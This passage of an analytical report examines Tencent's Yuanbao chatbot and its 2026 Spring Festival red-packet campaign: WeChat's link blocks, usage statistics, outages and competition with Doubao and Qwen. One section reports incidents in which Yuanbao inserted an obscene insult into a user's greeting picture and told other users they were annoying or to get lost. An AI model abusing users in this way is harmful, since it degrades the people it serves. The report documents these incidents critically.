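WeChat also blocked links to red packets from Baidu's AI assistant on 4 February, for the same reason. When DoNews reported that block, it mentioned that WeChat had already acted against Yuanbao, so WeChat appears to have blocked Yuanbao's links hours earlier.

By 6 February, WeChat had also restricted links to Alibaba's Qwen app. Alibaba was promoting Qwen with a campaign worth 3 billion yuan, three times Tencent's, which included milk tea for one cent a cup. Qwen switched to text codes, as Yuanbao had done. But from the afternoon of 6 February, people who received a Yuanbao or Qwen code in a WeChat chat could not copy it, according to Deep News' *Yuanbao Red Packet Passwords Now Shareable on WeChat*. To use a code, they had to type it out by hand.

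On the evening of 7 February, tests on Apple and Android phones between 21:29 and 21:49 found that people could copy Yuanbao's codes in WeChat again. The interruption had lasted a little over a day. The published tests did not cover Qwen's codes, so it is unclear whether Alibaba regained the same access at the same time.

### Why WeChat blocked a Tencent product

Ordinary enforcement explains most of what happened. The rule was more than six years old, Yuanbao's extra draws clearly broke it, and users were complaining. WeChat had also published a general notice about excessive holiday marketing shortly before it acted. In July 2026, the newspaper 鲁中晨报 reported that WeChat was restricting parking-payment pages that tricked drivers with false discounts and hidden close buttons. That case concerned deception, not rewards for sharing, so it is not a close parallel, but it shows that WeChat also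 enforced its rules on external links when no rival AI assistant was involved.

WeChat's delay in blocking the links is harder to explain. Tencent announced the giveaway a week before it began, and the rules included the reward for sharing, so WeChat could have objected before the first link appeared. But it allowed the links for three days, probably when they were most valuable. It may have favoured a Tencent product until the complaints became too strong. It may also have needed time to decide, which would fit the alleged letter's account of consultations with the legal and public relations teams.

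A more suspicious explanation is that WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links so that it could block its competitors' links without seeming unfair. The order of events fits, since WeChat blocked Baidu's and Alibaba's links within the next two days. IMD recounts that Tencent had also stopped people from sharing Alipay's red packets on WeChat in 2016, after Alibaba won the sponsorship of the Spring Festival Gala. By 2026 Tencent had more need to appear neutral, because China's industry ministry had told internet companies in 2021 to stop blocking one another's links without good reason. Huang argued that an exception for Yuanbao would have destroyed WeChat's credibility with other companies.

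WeChat would have blocked Yuanbao, Baidu and Qwen whether it was applying its rules fairly or only wanted to look fair, so we can't infer its motive from the order of the blocks. Better evidence would be a block on a rival's promotion that offered no reward for sharing, or proof that Yuanbao's codes worked again while Qwen's did not. WeChat cut off the main sharing route for a campaign that Tencent's chairman had personally promoted, and did so on the first withdrawal day, which counts against a staged punishment. If Tencent only wanted a pretext for blocking the others, it could have quietly removed Yuanbao's sharing reward first.

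Some observers instead saw the block as a sign of conflict within Tencent. Huang compared it to a power struggle in a wealthy household. Yuanbao belonged to Tencent's cloud group and WeChat to a separate business group, and WeChat publicly accused Yuanbao of harassing users when its managers could have settled the matter by telephone. Yuanbao's promise of urgent changes also suggests that its team did not have a replacement ready. WeChat had its own AI plans, and in June DoNews reported that Tencent was testing an AI agent for WeChat as a top strategic priority.

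However, there is more evidence of cooperation than of hostility. WeChat had been carrying Yuanbao's features since 2025, and in May 2026 it let people forward group conversations to Yuanbao for a summary. 刺猬公社 described the exchange on 4 February as peaceful and by the rules. Without any rivalry, the separation between the two teams may still have led to a campaign that Tencent had to block, even if each team did its own job well. Yuanbao's managers wanted as many users as possible, while WeChat's had to deal with people leaving their chat groups in annoyance.

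The best-supported explanation is that WeChat was enforcing its existing rule, and the complaints explain why it acted that week. Wanting to act against Baidu and Alibaba may have made the decision easier. The case for a feud depends mostly on Tencent's organisation chart.

### Packets released by the word "Yuanbao"

From about 10 February, there were reports that sending the word "Yuanbao" in a WeChat chat could also release a red packet from the giveaway. The word also means a gold or silver ingot, a traditional symbol of wealth, so people might well use it in a New Year greeting without thinking of the app.

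This feature is less well documented than the password packets. The totals that Tencent published on 17 February, as Deep News summarised them, do not count its packets separately, and it is unclear whether the sender earned anything or whether the recipient had to install Yuanbao.

Those two details matter because the feature could have fully restored the loop WeChat had blocked only if it rewarded senders and led recipients into Yuanbao. If it worked as described, it put the app's name and money back into WeChat conversations and spared people from copying a code. But if senders earned no draws when their friends claimed, they had little reason to send the word to every group they belonged to. And if recipients could take the money without opening Yuanbao, the packet advertised the app but did not bring in users.

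WeChat's rule on external links would not have applied in any of these cases, because a packet that appears when someone types a word is a feature of WeChat itself. Baidu and Alibaba could not have added one for their own assistants without WeChat's help. So Yuanbao could still have had an advantage over its rivals on WeChat, even though WeChat had blocked all three companies' links.

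## What did people do in the app, and how well did it hold up?

People trying to win red packets chatted with Yuanbao, answered quiz questions and made New Year pictures from templates. Tencent says they had completed more than a billion tasks in the app's "Create" section by 17 February. Tencent was rewarding people for trying its AI features, so that total is poor evidence that they wanted the results. The app crashed for a time on 2 February, and on New Year's Eve it put an obscene insult into a user's greeting picture. Yuanbao Pai, the new group-chat feature, amused some early testers, but critics saw little reason for anyone to leave their WeChat groups for it.

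### Chatting, quizzes and pictures

Tencent designed the tasks to introduce people to the assistant. Dolphin Research's *Another base-stealing moment* (2026), an investment commentary from the week before the campaign, noted that users would have to try Yuanbao's new AI features to collect their red packets. The simplest task was to chat with the AI.

To make pictures, users went to the "Create" section, which offered more than 400 Spring Festival templates. With a template, they didn't have to describe a picture in words. Tencent had also just added Hunyuan Image-to-Image 3.0, a model that makes a new picture from one the user supplies, such as a selfie.

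"Money Full Bag" was the most popular template in every age group, according to Deep News's summary of Tencent's closing report. People under 20 preferred tools for making funny pictures, which they used for meme battles instead of ordinary greetings. Those aged 30 to 40 favoured a template for New Year posts on WeChat's Moments.

In the blessing packets, Yuanbao asked the questions and the user answered. Some required a phrase containing the word "horse", and others a line of poetry, a song title or the solution to a physics problem. Users could unlock voice packets by shouting "giddy-up" or singing "Tao Ma Gan", a pop song about a herdsman's lasso. They also tried joke answers that begin with the character for horse, such as Ma Yinglong, a brand best known for haemorrhoid cream. This was good holiday fun, but people don't learn much about what a chatbot can do for them by reciting poems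 to it.

### Tencent's usage figures

Tencent published three usage figures on 6 February, reported by Deep News, and a total for creations on 17 February.

| Tencent's figure | Date | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Use of image generation up 30-fold | 6 February | The level before the campaign page opened on 1 February, which Tencent did not give |
| More than eight rounds of questions and answers a day by new users | 6 February | None |
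| Average daily time per user up more than 80% | 6 February | Apparently also the level before 1 February |
| More than 1 billion creation tasks | 17 February | None; a running total since 1 February |

The 30-fold rise in pictures came from both more users and more pictures per user. A large multiple is easy to reach from a low starting point. Suppose Yuanbao's users made two pictures a day for every 100 people before the campaign. If the number of users then doubled, a 30-fold rise in the total would mean 30 pictures a day for every 100 people, and most users would still make none on a given day.

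The 80% rise in time per user is similarly hard to interpret without a starting figure, because it could mean an increase from five minutes a day to nine or from one minute to 1.8. People may also have spent some of the extra time using their draws on the campaign page.

Eight rounds a day is respectable for people who had just installed a chatbot. But chatting was one of the rewarded tasks, and without a figure for earlier newcomers it's impossible to tell how much of the conversation the rewards produced. All three figures also come from the first days of the campaign, when WeChat had only just blocked the links. Deep News's summary of Tencent's closing report doesn't include updated figures.

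People made a billion creations in 16 days, or about 62 million a day. The campaign had at least 34 million participants, so the average was at most about 29 each, or just under two a day.

If each creation earned one draw, creations accounted for about 28% of the 3.6 billion draws. Sharing accounted for at most about 6%, which leaves roughly two-thirds for logging in, chatting and other tasks.

### Why paid use is weak evidence

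A "Money Full Bag" picture that someone sends to forty relatives adds as much to Tencent's count of one billion as one that someone makes only to earn a draw and never looks at again. The count therefore doesn't show how many people made pictures they didn't want.

Tencent did not release figures with its closing report on how many pictures people saved or sent, how often they kept creating after earning all the draws available that day, or what the same people did after the money stopped. These figures would be more informative, especially the last.

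Some of the use was clearly sincere, since nobody needed to hold a meme battle to earn a draw, and people who post a picture on Moments show it to everyone they know. But these examples come from Tencent's promotion of its own campaign, and they are all about New Year greetings. Someone who wants a picture of a lucky horse in February may have no use for another until the next holiday.

### Who took part

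Tencent said 49% of active participants were in third-tier, fourth-tier and smaller cities. Chinese businesses rank cities by size and wealth, with Beijing and Shanghai in the first tier, so this group covers provincial cities and country towns. The campaign reached far beyond the big-city office workers who might be expected to try a chatbot first, but small-town users were not overrepresented, since well over half of China's population lives in such places.

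The holiday may have raised the figure, because millions of people who work in large cities go home to smaller places for the New Year. A programmer who works in Shenzhen but opened Yuanbao at a parent's house might have counted as a small-town user. Deep News does not explain whether Tencent sorted people by where they lived or where they were at the time.

Tencent had good reason to want these users. 刺猬公社 pointed out that old people and children contributed considerably to Doubao's daily use, and several users said Doubao was well known in their family chat groups. To get a very large number of daily users, a company has to reach people who don't follow technology, and at New Year those people are often with a younger relative who can install an app for them.

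### What Yuanbao Pai offered

Members of a Yuanbao Pai group summon the AI by typing @Yuanbao, as Wu explained in *AI gets social in China* (2026). They can ask it to answer a question, summarise the conversation or set a reminder. It can also run daily check-ins where members report that they have exercised or studied. Li compared the AI to a group secretary and said it could also turn members' photos into memes and stickers.

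Lu reported in *Tencent tests group-based AI social feature for Yuanbao assistant* that the groups also had audio and video functions that drew on Tencent Meeting. Members could share a screen or hold a meeting, and Tencent planned to let them watch films and listen to music together. According to DoNews, members could watch the NBA All-Star events live from 14 to 16 February and ask Yuanbao questions during the broadcast.

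Tencent began testing the feature on 26 January, exactly twelve years after it introduced red packets on WeChat. At first only invited testers could create a group, and everyone else needed an invitation to join one. Li expected the feature to open to the public after the Spring Festival, but Tencent opened it on 1 February so that it was ready when the red packets arrived.

Dolphin Research tried the early version with friends and family and enjoyed it. The testers found sharing the AI's jokes with friends fresher than talking to it alone, and thought the AI was a handy helper for their parents. But moving a file from a WeChat chat into a Yuanbao group was awkward, because they had to download it to the phone and upload it again.

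Tencent has published little about how much people used the groups. It gave out 11 million red packets in them, about 690,000 a day, but these were another reward and don't show how much people talked to one another. Tencent also said that 47% of participants came from third-tier and smaller cities.

### Why leave a WeChat group?

Ma Jinnan tried Yuanbao Pai in its first two days and found it stiff and hard to follow. He wrote that new users wondered how it differed from the WeChat groups they used every day. People already had too many groups, and moving one to Yuanbao meant persuading every member to move.

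He also doubted that people wanted an AI in their chats. Friends chat to enjoy one another's company and often talk nonsense on purpose, so an assistant that gives correct answers is like a stranger joining their table at a bar. He accepted that an AI could take minutes and track tasks in work groups, but thought it could do this privately for each person without adding messages to a crowded chat.

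His argument about moving groups is stronger than his argument about friends. Dolphin Research's testers liked having the AI among friends, although investment analysts trying a new product are not typical users. A family can also watch a match together on Yuanbao for one evening without giving up its WeChat group. That gives people a reason to visit occasionally, but Tencent needed much more than that if it wanted them to use the app every day.

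Tencent does not appear to have answered the complaint directly. Lu said that keeping the feature separate let Tencent experiment more freely in Yuanbao without putting its main platforms at risk. Dolphin Research agreed and expected successful features to move into WeChat later. Many people don't want an AI in their private chats, and a mistake in WeChat would affect far more people than one in Yuanbao. These are reasons for Tencent to experiment in a separate app, but they don't give families a reason to use it.

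From May, Yuanbao could summarize forwarded WeChat conversations, which gave people some of the benefit of AI in a group chat without moving the group to another app. In November, 字母榜 (2026) still complained in *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* that AI could not join family groups. WeChat was by then testing its own assistant, Xiaowei, but users could not add it to a group as a member and had to open it from a menu beside the chat box. Unlike Ma Jinnan, 字母榜 believed that families would welcome an AI in their chats, but both thought Tencent's AI belonged in WeChat, where people already talked.

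### The crash on 2 February

The Yuanbao app crashed on 2 February, the second day of the giveaway, according to 刺猬公社. Tencent said a surge in traffic had made some services briefly unstable, and it later restored them. 刺猬公社 does not report how long the crash lasted or how many people it affected.

Tencent's explanation is plausible. Yuanbao's campaign brought many people to the app at the same moment each midnight. Users were also asking for far more pictures than usual, and generating a picture takes much more computing than showing a prize. Dolphin Research had warned a week earlier that Tencent would need plenty of computing power for its new group chats, at a time when the whole industry was short of it. However, Tencent did not say which services had failed, so the trouble may have been in the campaign page rather than the AI.

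Alibaba's Qwen app also suffered local outages four days later, on 6 February, as its own giveaway began, so such trouble was not unique to Yuanbao. Alibaba said it was "urgently adding resources" (Chen, 2026, *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*). Yuanbao's brief crash probably did little lasting harm, since its campaign had another two weeks to run and people who came for the money had a reason to try again.

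### The insult on New Year's Eve

On 16 February, New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao to make a greeting picture, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). The early versions were harmless, but he was unhappy with them and gave it about five instructions. The last version replaced a wish for a happy New Year and a smooth career with an obscene insult about his mother. He said he had not used forbidden words or hinted at anything of the kind.

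The case reached the press about a week later. Yuanbao's official account apologised in a comment under a post about it and blamed abnormal output from the model during a conversation of several turns. Tencent said it had corrected the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also recorded the case in its incident database. The AI-generated entry, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), classed it as a harm to the man's dignity and personal rights.

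Tencent had apologised for something similar six weeks earlier. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) describes a user who wanted help with a website's code, to whom Yuanbao replied, "Why are you so annoying?" Other users published screenshots in which it told them to get lost. According to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026), Tencent called this a rare malfunction, said neither the users nor any employee had caused it, and promised technical improvements.

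In both January and February, the abuse came while people were asking for changes to earlier work. A chatbot normally processes the previous conversation along with each new request, so when it receives a fifth instruction, it also processes the first four and the rejected drafts. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many impatient replies to dissatisfied customers, so a long series of complaints may make an angry reply more likely. That would fit Tencent's remark about conversations of several turns, but the company gave no more detail about the cause in its apologies.

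Tencent was probably right that such outputs were rare. But even a very rare fault will occur when people complete a billion tasks. If one creation in 100 million contained an insult, there would be about ten. So besides making the fault rarer, the app needs to check each result before the user sees it. This is harder with pictures than with chat replies because the software first has to read the words in the image.

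The man in Xi'an kept revising his picture, which someone interested only in a red-packet draw would have had little reason to do. He seems to have been the kind of user Tencent was hoping for, one who wanted the assistant to make something for him.

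## How did Yuanbao fare against Doubao over the holiday?

Doubao stayed well ahead of Yuanbao. Yuanbao took first place on Apple's chart of free apps in China on 1 February and held it for five days, and Tencent said the app's daily users peaked above 50 million. On New Year's Eve, QuestMobile counted 40.5 million Yuanbao users and 144.5 million Doubao users. Yuanbao had grown much faster in percentage terms, but Doubao had added more users, so the gap widened. ByteDance also had the Spring Festival Gala, which had greatly boosted WeChat's red packets in 2015.

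### The four campaigns

Tencent announced its giveaway on 25 January, before its rivals, but Baidu was the first to pay. 杨 dates the start of Baidu's campaign to 26 January, while Qingshan gives 27 January and reports that more than a million people took part. Either way, Baidu's users were collecting money at least five days before Yuanbao's.

| Assistant | Dates | What the company offered | What users did | What carried it |
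|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie (Baidu) | 26 January to 12 March | 500 million yuan | Tried AI effects and collected cards | Baidu's search app |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1 to 17 February | Up to 1 billion yuan | Logged in, did AI tasks and shared packets | WeChat and QQ |
| Qwen app (Alibaba) | From 6 February | 3 billion yuan | Mostly ordered goods through the AI | Taobao, Alipay and Alibaba's travel and ticket services |
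| Doubao (ByteDance) | 13 to 16 February | Cash and more than 100,000 prizes, with no stated total | Made greetings and pictures, and joined draws during the Gala | The Gala and ByteDance's video app Douyin |

Baidu's assistant was the easiest for newcomers to join. It sits inside a search app with 700 million monthly users, so people could join without installing anything. Qingshan put the assistant's monthly users above 200 million, yet the separate Ernie app never passed 826,000 daily users, according to Morgan Stanley's analysis of QuestMobile data, summarised in Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026). A comparison of stand-alone chatbot apps therefore leaves out most of Baidu's audience.

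Alibaba gave out 25-yuan vouchers with no minimum purchase. TMTPost's essay on what such subsidies achieve, *从硅谷到春晚* (2026), notes that people could use most of the money only by having the AI place an order. Qwen's president, Wu Jia, said the app took ten million orders in the first nine hours. By 23 February, customers had placed about 200 million orders and bought 102 million drinks, more than half of them milk tea. Those who bought drinks this way had learned at least one practical use for the Qwen app.

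Doubao's cash campaign was short, but its packets appear larger than Yuanbao's average of at most 0.28 yuan a draw. Most users reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, with 1.66 and 1.88 yuan common, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. A win of 1.66 yuan equals about six average Yuanbao draws. But this comparison overstates Doubao's advantage, because people who win nothing rarely post about it, while the Yuanbao average includes any draws that paid nothing.

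The announced sums also understate how much Tencent's rivals spent. Morgan Stanley estimated that Alibaba had spent more than 5 billion yuan by multiplying 200 million orders by 25 yuan, a rough method because it assumes a full voucher on every order. The bank estimated that ByteDance had spent far more than 1.5 billion, since the prizes alone were worth about that much. With Tencent's 1 billion and Baidu's 500 million, the total comes to at least 8 billion yuan, and Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) also gives more than 8 billion. Some English translations mistakenly give 80 billion.

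Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) cites the research firm DataEye's higher estimate of more than 10 billion yuan in total across Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. ("Tofu buns" is a machine translation of "Doubao".) But DataEye's separate figures are 1 billion, 1.5 to 2 billion and 6 billion, which add up to 9 billion at most. On any of these estimates, Tencent's giveaway was roughly an eighth of the total or less.

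### Doubao at the Gala

ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine, became the Gala's exclusive AI cloud partner. It had supported Douyin's livestreams of the Gala for five years and handled 70.3 billion red-packet interactions on Douyin during the 2021 show, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*.

Most viewers have no use for a cloud-computing company, so ByteDance used the partnership to promote its chatbot, Doubao. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) observed that Doubao was more prominent on screen than Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Cheng, in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*, describes how the hosts kept urging viewers to open Doubao and make a New Year greeting or a profile picture. ByteDance's AI also produced the scenery for some acts, including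 a dance among painted flowers, and the hosts revealed this only after the segment ended.

The gala reached 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). During the broadcast, Doubao held three rounds of draws for prizes that included humanoid robots, drones, the use of a Mercedes and cash packets of up to 8,888 yuan. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) points out that the robots and cars ran on Doubao's own model, so the prizes were also advertisements. If Morgan Stanley's valuation is right, the prizes were worth about 15,000 yuan each on average, which seems high given that they also included smart speakers.

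Tencent had used much the same method in 2015. Ma Huateng wanted to bring that moment back, but in 2026 a competitor had the television show that had made it possible, so Tencent had to create its own occasion and spread it over 17 days.

ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao, more than 100 million greetings and more than 50 million themed avatars. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* attributes the 1.9 billion interactions to the almost five-hour broadcast, while Nikkei Asia and Cheng attribute them to the whole of New Year's Eve. It is unclear what ByteDance counted as an interaction. WeChat's 11 billion shakes at the 2015 Gala are a poor comparison, because shaking a phone took a second and required almost no computing from Tencent.

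The load on those computers was heavy in 2026. At 9:46 pm, when a host opened another round, Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens (fragments of words or images) in one minute. A Volcano Engine executive told Cheng's publication that a red-packet request needs less than one ten-thousandth of a unit of computing power, while an AI picture can need about ten units. On those figures, one such picture needs at least as much computing as 100,000 red-packet requests. Ma had worried about the same problem for Yuanbao, and Qingshan reports that he personally asked whether the team had enough chips for its busiest hours.

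Doubao users made 150 million greetings and avatars on New Year's Eve, while Yuanbao averaged roughly 60 million creations a day during its campaign. Both companies rewarded the activity they counted. New Year's Eve is also the peak day for greetings, so Yuanbao's total that day may have been far above its average.

### First place on Apple's chart

Doubao had spent months at the top of Apple's free-app chart when Yuanbao passed it on 1 February. The lead then changed hands several times.

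| Date | First place | Yuanbao | Doubao | Qwen app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 February | Yuanbao | 1 | Below Yuanbao | Below Yuanbao |
| 4 February | Yuanbao | 1 | 5 | Not in the top five |
| 5 February | Yuanbao | 1 | Below Yuanbao | Below Yuanbao |
| 6 February | Qwen app | Below Qwen | Below Qwen | 1 |
| 7 February | Qwen app | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 and 9 February | Qwen app | Below Qwen | Below Qwen | 1 |
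| 10 February | Qwen app | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 to 13 February | Qwen app | Below Qwen | Below Qwen | 1 |
| 17 February | Ant Afu | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The ranks come from 杨, 刺猬公社, Diandian Data and Caixin, including Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, was offering cash to new users of its health assistant, Ant Afu. Doubao returned to first place after the Gala, and Diandian Data credits this largely to Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's new video-making model.

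Doubao fell to fifth on Apple's chart on 4 February, but the chart mainly reflects how many people have recently downloaded an app, not how many use it. Two of the four apps above Doubao, a version of Douyin for longer videos and a music service, also belonged to ByteDance.

Suppose one app has 100 million daily users and gains 200,000 downloads today, while another has five million daily users and gains a million downloads. The second app will rank higher on the download chart despite having far fewer users. As an app spreads, fewer people are left to download it, so a very popular app can slip down the chart while its use is still growing.

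Yuanbao dropped from second place in the download rankings on 7 February to sixth on the 10th, after WeChat had blocked its links and Alibaba had begun paying for milk tea. Fewer people were installing Yuanbao, but QuestMobile's count of its weekly users rose throughout the campaign, as people who already had the app kept coming back for their draws.

An app's rank also depends on other apps' downloads. Diandian Data found that Yuanbao's downloads declined after the Qwen and Doubao campaigns began, although it was back in second place by 17 February. The chart covers only iPhones, while most people in China use Android phones. Diandian Data found that Doubao dominated both downloads and use when Android was included.

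Yuanbao's first place on the iPhone app chart was not evidence that it had overtaken Doubao, but Tencent still had reason to be pleased with those five days. The ranking showed that the giveaway could get people to install a chatbot they had previously ignored, and it put Yuanbao in front of iPhone owners looking for new apps.

### How many people used each app

Tencent announced Yuanbao's best figures on 18 February, according to KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs* and Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Yuanbao App Achieves 50 Million Daily and 114 Million Monthly*. Outside estimates come mainly from QuestMobile and from AICPB, a site that tracks Chinese chatbots. Pan and Goh of Reuters covered AICPB's figures on 25 February. Tencent, QuestMobile and AICPB count differently, so their figures shouldn't be compared with one another.

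| App | Number of users | Date | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | More than 50 million | Announced 18 February | Daily users at the peak, according to Tencent | Deep News |
| Yuanbao | 114 million | Announced 18 February | Monthly users, according to Tencent | KrASIA |
| Yuanbao | From 7 million to 40.5 million | January to 16 February | Daily users, QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn |
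| Yuanbao | From 20 million to 50 million | Early February to 16 February | Daily users, AICPB | Pan and Goh |
| Doubao | More than 100 million | December 2025 | Daily users, according to unnamed sources | 刺猬公社 |
| Doubao | From 84 million to 144.5 million | 10 to 16 February | Daily users, QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn |
| Doubao | More than 100 million | 16 February | Daily users, AICPB | Pan and Goh |
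| Qwen app | From 7.07 million to 73.52 million | Before the campaign to 7 February | Daily users, QuestMobile | TMTPost, Michigan Public |
| Qwen app | From under 10 million to 30 million | Early February to 16 February | Daily users, AICPB | Pan and Goh |

QuestMobile's figures show that Yuanbao grew faster than Doubao in percentage terms but fell further behind in the number of daily users. Yuanbao's daily users rose almost sixfold and Doubao's by about 72%, but Yuanbao gained 33.5 million and Doubao 60.5 million, so the gap widened from 77 million to 104 million. The starting figures are from different dates, January for Yuanbao and 10 February for Doubao, but this hardly matters with a gap so large. Doubao's lead did shrink as a ratio, from twelve times as many daily users as Yuanbao at the start to fewer than four times as many on New Year's Eve.

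AICPB's count shows Yuanbao doing better, at about half of Doubao's level on New Year's Eve, but its early-February figure for Doubao seems implausibly low. Pan and Goh report that Doubao's daily users had quadrupled since early February, which implies only about 25 million then, barely more than Yuanbao had. QuestMobile counted 155 million weekly Doubao users in early December, and Caixin gives 78.7 million daily users for 7 February. It is more likely that AICPB missed many of Doubao's regular users than that two-thirds of them stopped using it just before the holiday.

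The two firms also disagree about who came second. QuestMobile's peak for the Qwen app is far above its peak for Yuanbao, while AICPB has Yuanbao at 50 million users and Qwen at 30 million. Nikkei Asia, using data from a third firm, MoonFox, also put Yuanbao second. All three sources put Doubao first. Timing may explain part of the disagreement over Qwen, because QuestMobile's peak for the app fell on the second day of its free milk tea campaign and AICPB's fell on New Year's Eve. But timing can't explain all of it, because AICPB found no day on which Qwen had more than 30 million users.

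Sources also disagree on Qwen's starting figure. TMTPost gives 7.07 million daily users, while Wallstreetcn's summary of Morgan Stanley puts the number at about 17 million. That summary also gives 17 million as Qwen's average weekly users before the campaign, so the daily figure is probably the weekly one used by mistake. Based on TMTPost's figure, the Qwen app gained about 66 million daily users in the campaign's first two days.

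Many of those people had apparently come to look around. According to QuestMobile, only 27% of the Qwen app's users took part in the promotion on 7 February. About 54 million others opened the app without taking part, more than seven times its daily audience before the campaign. Some may have tried and failed to get a voucher, since the app was having outages as the promotion began.

QuestMobile also measured how long people spent in each app. In the week of the Gala, the average Doubao user spent 8.7 minutes a day in the app, down from 10.2 minutes before. Yuanbao users averaged about 6.5 minutes over the three holiday weeks, 32% less than in January. Qwen's average fell to three minutes.

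This is hard to reconcile with Tencent's statement on 6 February that the average time each user spent in Yuanbao was up by more than 80%. QuestMobile's average for that week was 6.7 minutes, and its January level works out at about 9.6. Tencent may have used a different starting point or counted time differently, but it published neither figure behind the increase. A fall is easier to explain than a rise, because tens of millions of newcomers, many of whom wanted only the money, would have lowered the average set by people who already liked the app.

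### Why Doubao was ahead

Doubao had much of its lead before the holiday. ByteDance released it nine months before Yuanbao, and by the end of 2025 it had a large number of regular users who didn't need a red packet as a reason to open it. But an early start isn't enough. Baidu opened Ernie to the public in August 2023, the same month Doubao appeared, and Ernie's stand-alone app had fewer than a million daily users at its holiday peak.

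ByteDance could also advertise Doubao to the many users of Douyin, China's version of TikTok. Asia Society attributes part of Doubao's popularity to its integration into Douyin, but doesn't measure how much. A person close to ByteDance told the Chinese press that Doubao had cost less to market than any other ByteDance product that reached 100 million daily users. The low cost could mean that people liked Doubao and recommended it, or that ByteDance advertised it on Douyin instead of buying ads elsewhere. The source also had an interest in making Doubao look good.

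The size of ByteDance's audience can't explain Doubao's lead, because Tencent's WeChat is even larger than ByteDance's Douyin. But it is easier to promote something on Douyin. Douyin chooses which videos to show people, so ByteDance can include Doubao among them. WeChat is mostly conversations between people who know one another. Yuanbao's giveaway had to interrupt those conversations to spread, and WeChat stopped it within four days.

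Doubao was also popular with the old people and children whom other chatbots had trouble reaching. Diandian Data found that Doubao's users were spread fairly evenly across age groups, with a far larger share over 50 than similar apps had. Nearly half of Yuanbao's users, 48.6%, were between 31 and 40, and the Qwen app had attracted many people between 24 and 30. Wide appeal gives an app more potential users, but it is also partly a result of success, because any app with more than 100 million users will have had to move beyond office workers in their thirties.

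The Gala explains much of the jump in Doubao's use on New Year's Eve, when the app peaked while the hosts were telling viewers to use it, but it doesn't explain the 84 million people who were using Doubao each day a week earlier. The Gala didn't cause all of the jump either, because Yuanbao also peaked that day with no part in the show. People were sending greetings that evening, and chatbots are useful for writing them. ByteDance had also just released Seedance 2.0 and a new version of Doubao's main model, on 12 and 14 February, so the effects of the show and the new software are difficult to separate.

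That leaves the possibility that people simply preferred Doubao. The delivery driver who told Michigan Public that he had tried Qwen for a free milk tea went straight back to Doubao because he liked it better. The NetEase commentary from December 2026 argued that the giveaway had proved Tencent's power to direct traffic, but not that its AI product was as competitive. One driver and one columnist are weak evidence. The time people spent in the apps is better evidence, and before the holiday it was nearly the same, at 10.2 minutes a day for Doubao and about 9.6 for Yuanbao. The people who chose Yuanbao without being paid seem to have found it about as useful as Doubao's users found Doubao, though there were far fewer of them.

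Doubao's large existing audience explains most of its lead, and the Gala explains why the lead grew that week. The near-equal times also suggest that before the giveaway, most people had no reason to choose Yuanbao over an assistant they already had, and that this hurt Tencent more than any dislike of Yuanbao did. The one-billion-yuan giveaway gave people a reason to choose it for 17 days.

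## How many of the new users stayed?

Few of the people who came to Yuanbao for the giveaway kept using it daily. By early March the app's daily users had fallen almost to their January level. In September 2026 Yuanbao had about 37 million monthly users, roughly 13% more than a year earlier, while the number of people using any stand-alone AI app had grown by 82%. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, acknowledged that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected. By then Tencent was counting more on WorkBuddy, an assistant for office work, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat.

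### From February to September

Tencent does not appear to have published how many of the people who installed Yuanbao in February still opened it months later. The available figures are totals, which can't measure retention because they combine arrivals and departures. If ten million giveaway users stayed and ten million older users left, the total would be the same as before the giveaway.

| Period | Yuanbao's users | Basis |
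|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 32.9 million a month | Caixin |
| January 2026 | About 7 million a day | QuestMobile |
| February 2026 | 17.2 million a day on average | QuestMobile |
| February 2026 | 114 million a month | Tencent |
| Early March 2026 | Almost back to the daily level before the campaign | Morgan Stanley |
| June 2026 | About 50 million a month | Worked out from the September figure |
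| September 2026 | 37.33 million a month | Third-party count, probably QuestMobile |

The February average in *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a Nomura research note, is well under half of the 40.5 million users QuestMobile counted on New Year's Eve, so the peak was brief. In a review of the holiday summarised in Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), Morgan Stanley found that Yuanbao had the steepest fall in users of the three main chatbots. Doubao also lost users after the Gala but settled above its earlier level.

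The September figure comes from the NetEase commentary, which ranks Yuanbao fourth in China and reports a 25.1% fall in one quarter. That implies about 49.8 million monthly users in June, so many people still opened Yuanbao occasionally in early summer, even though its daily audience had shrunk months before.

The commentary attributes its numbers only to third-party monitoring, but they almost certainly come from QuestMobile. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) reproduces the text of the third-quarter report the firm published on 20 October. The text gives the same monthly user counts as the commentary for Doubao (419 million), Qwen (158 million) and DeepSeek (123 million), but does not state Yuanbao's total. The commentary's yearly growth rates also imply that Doubao had 172 million monthly users and DeepSeek 145 million in September 2025, which matches the earlier counts to the million.

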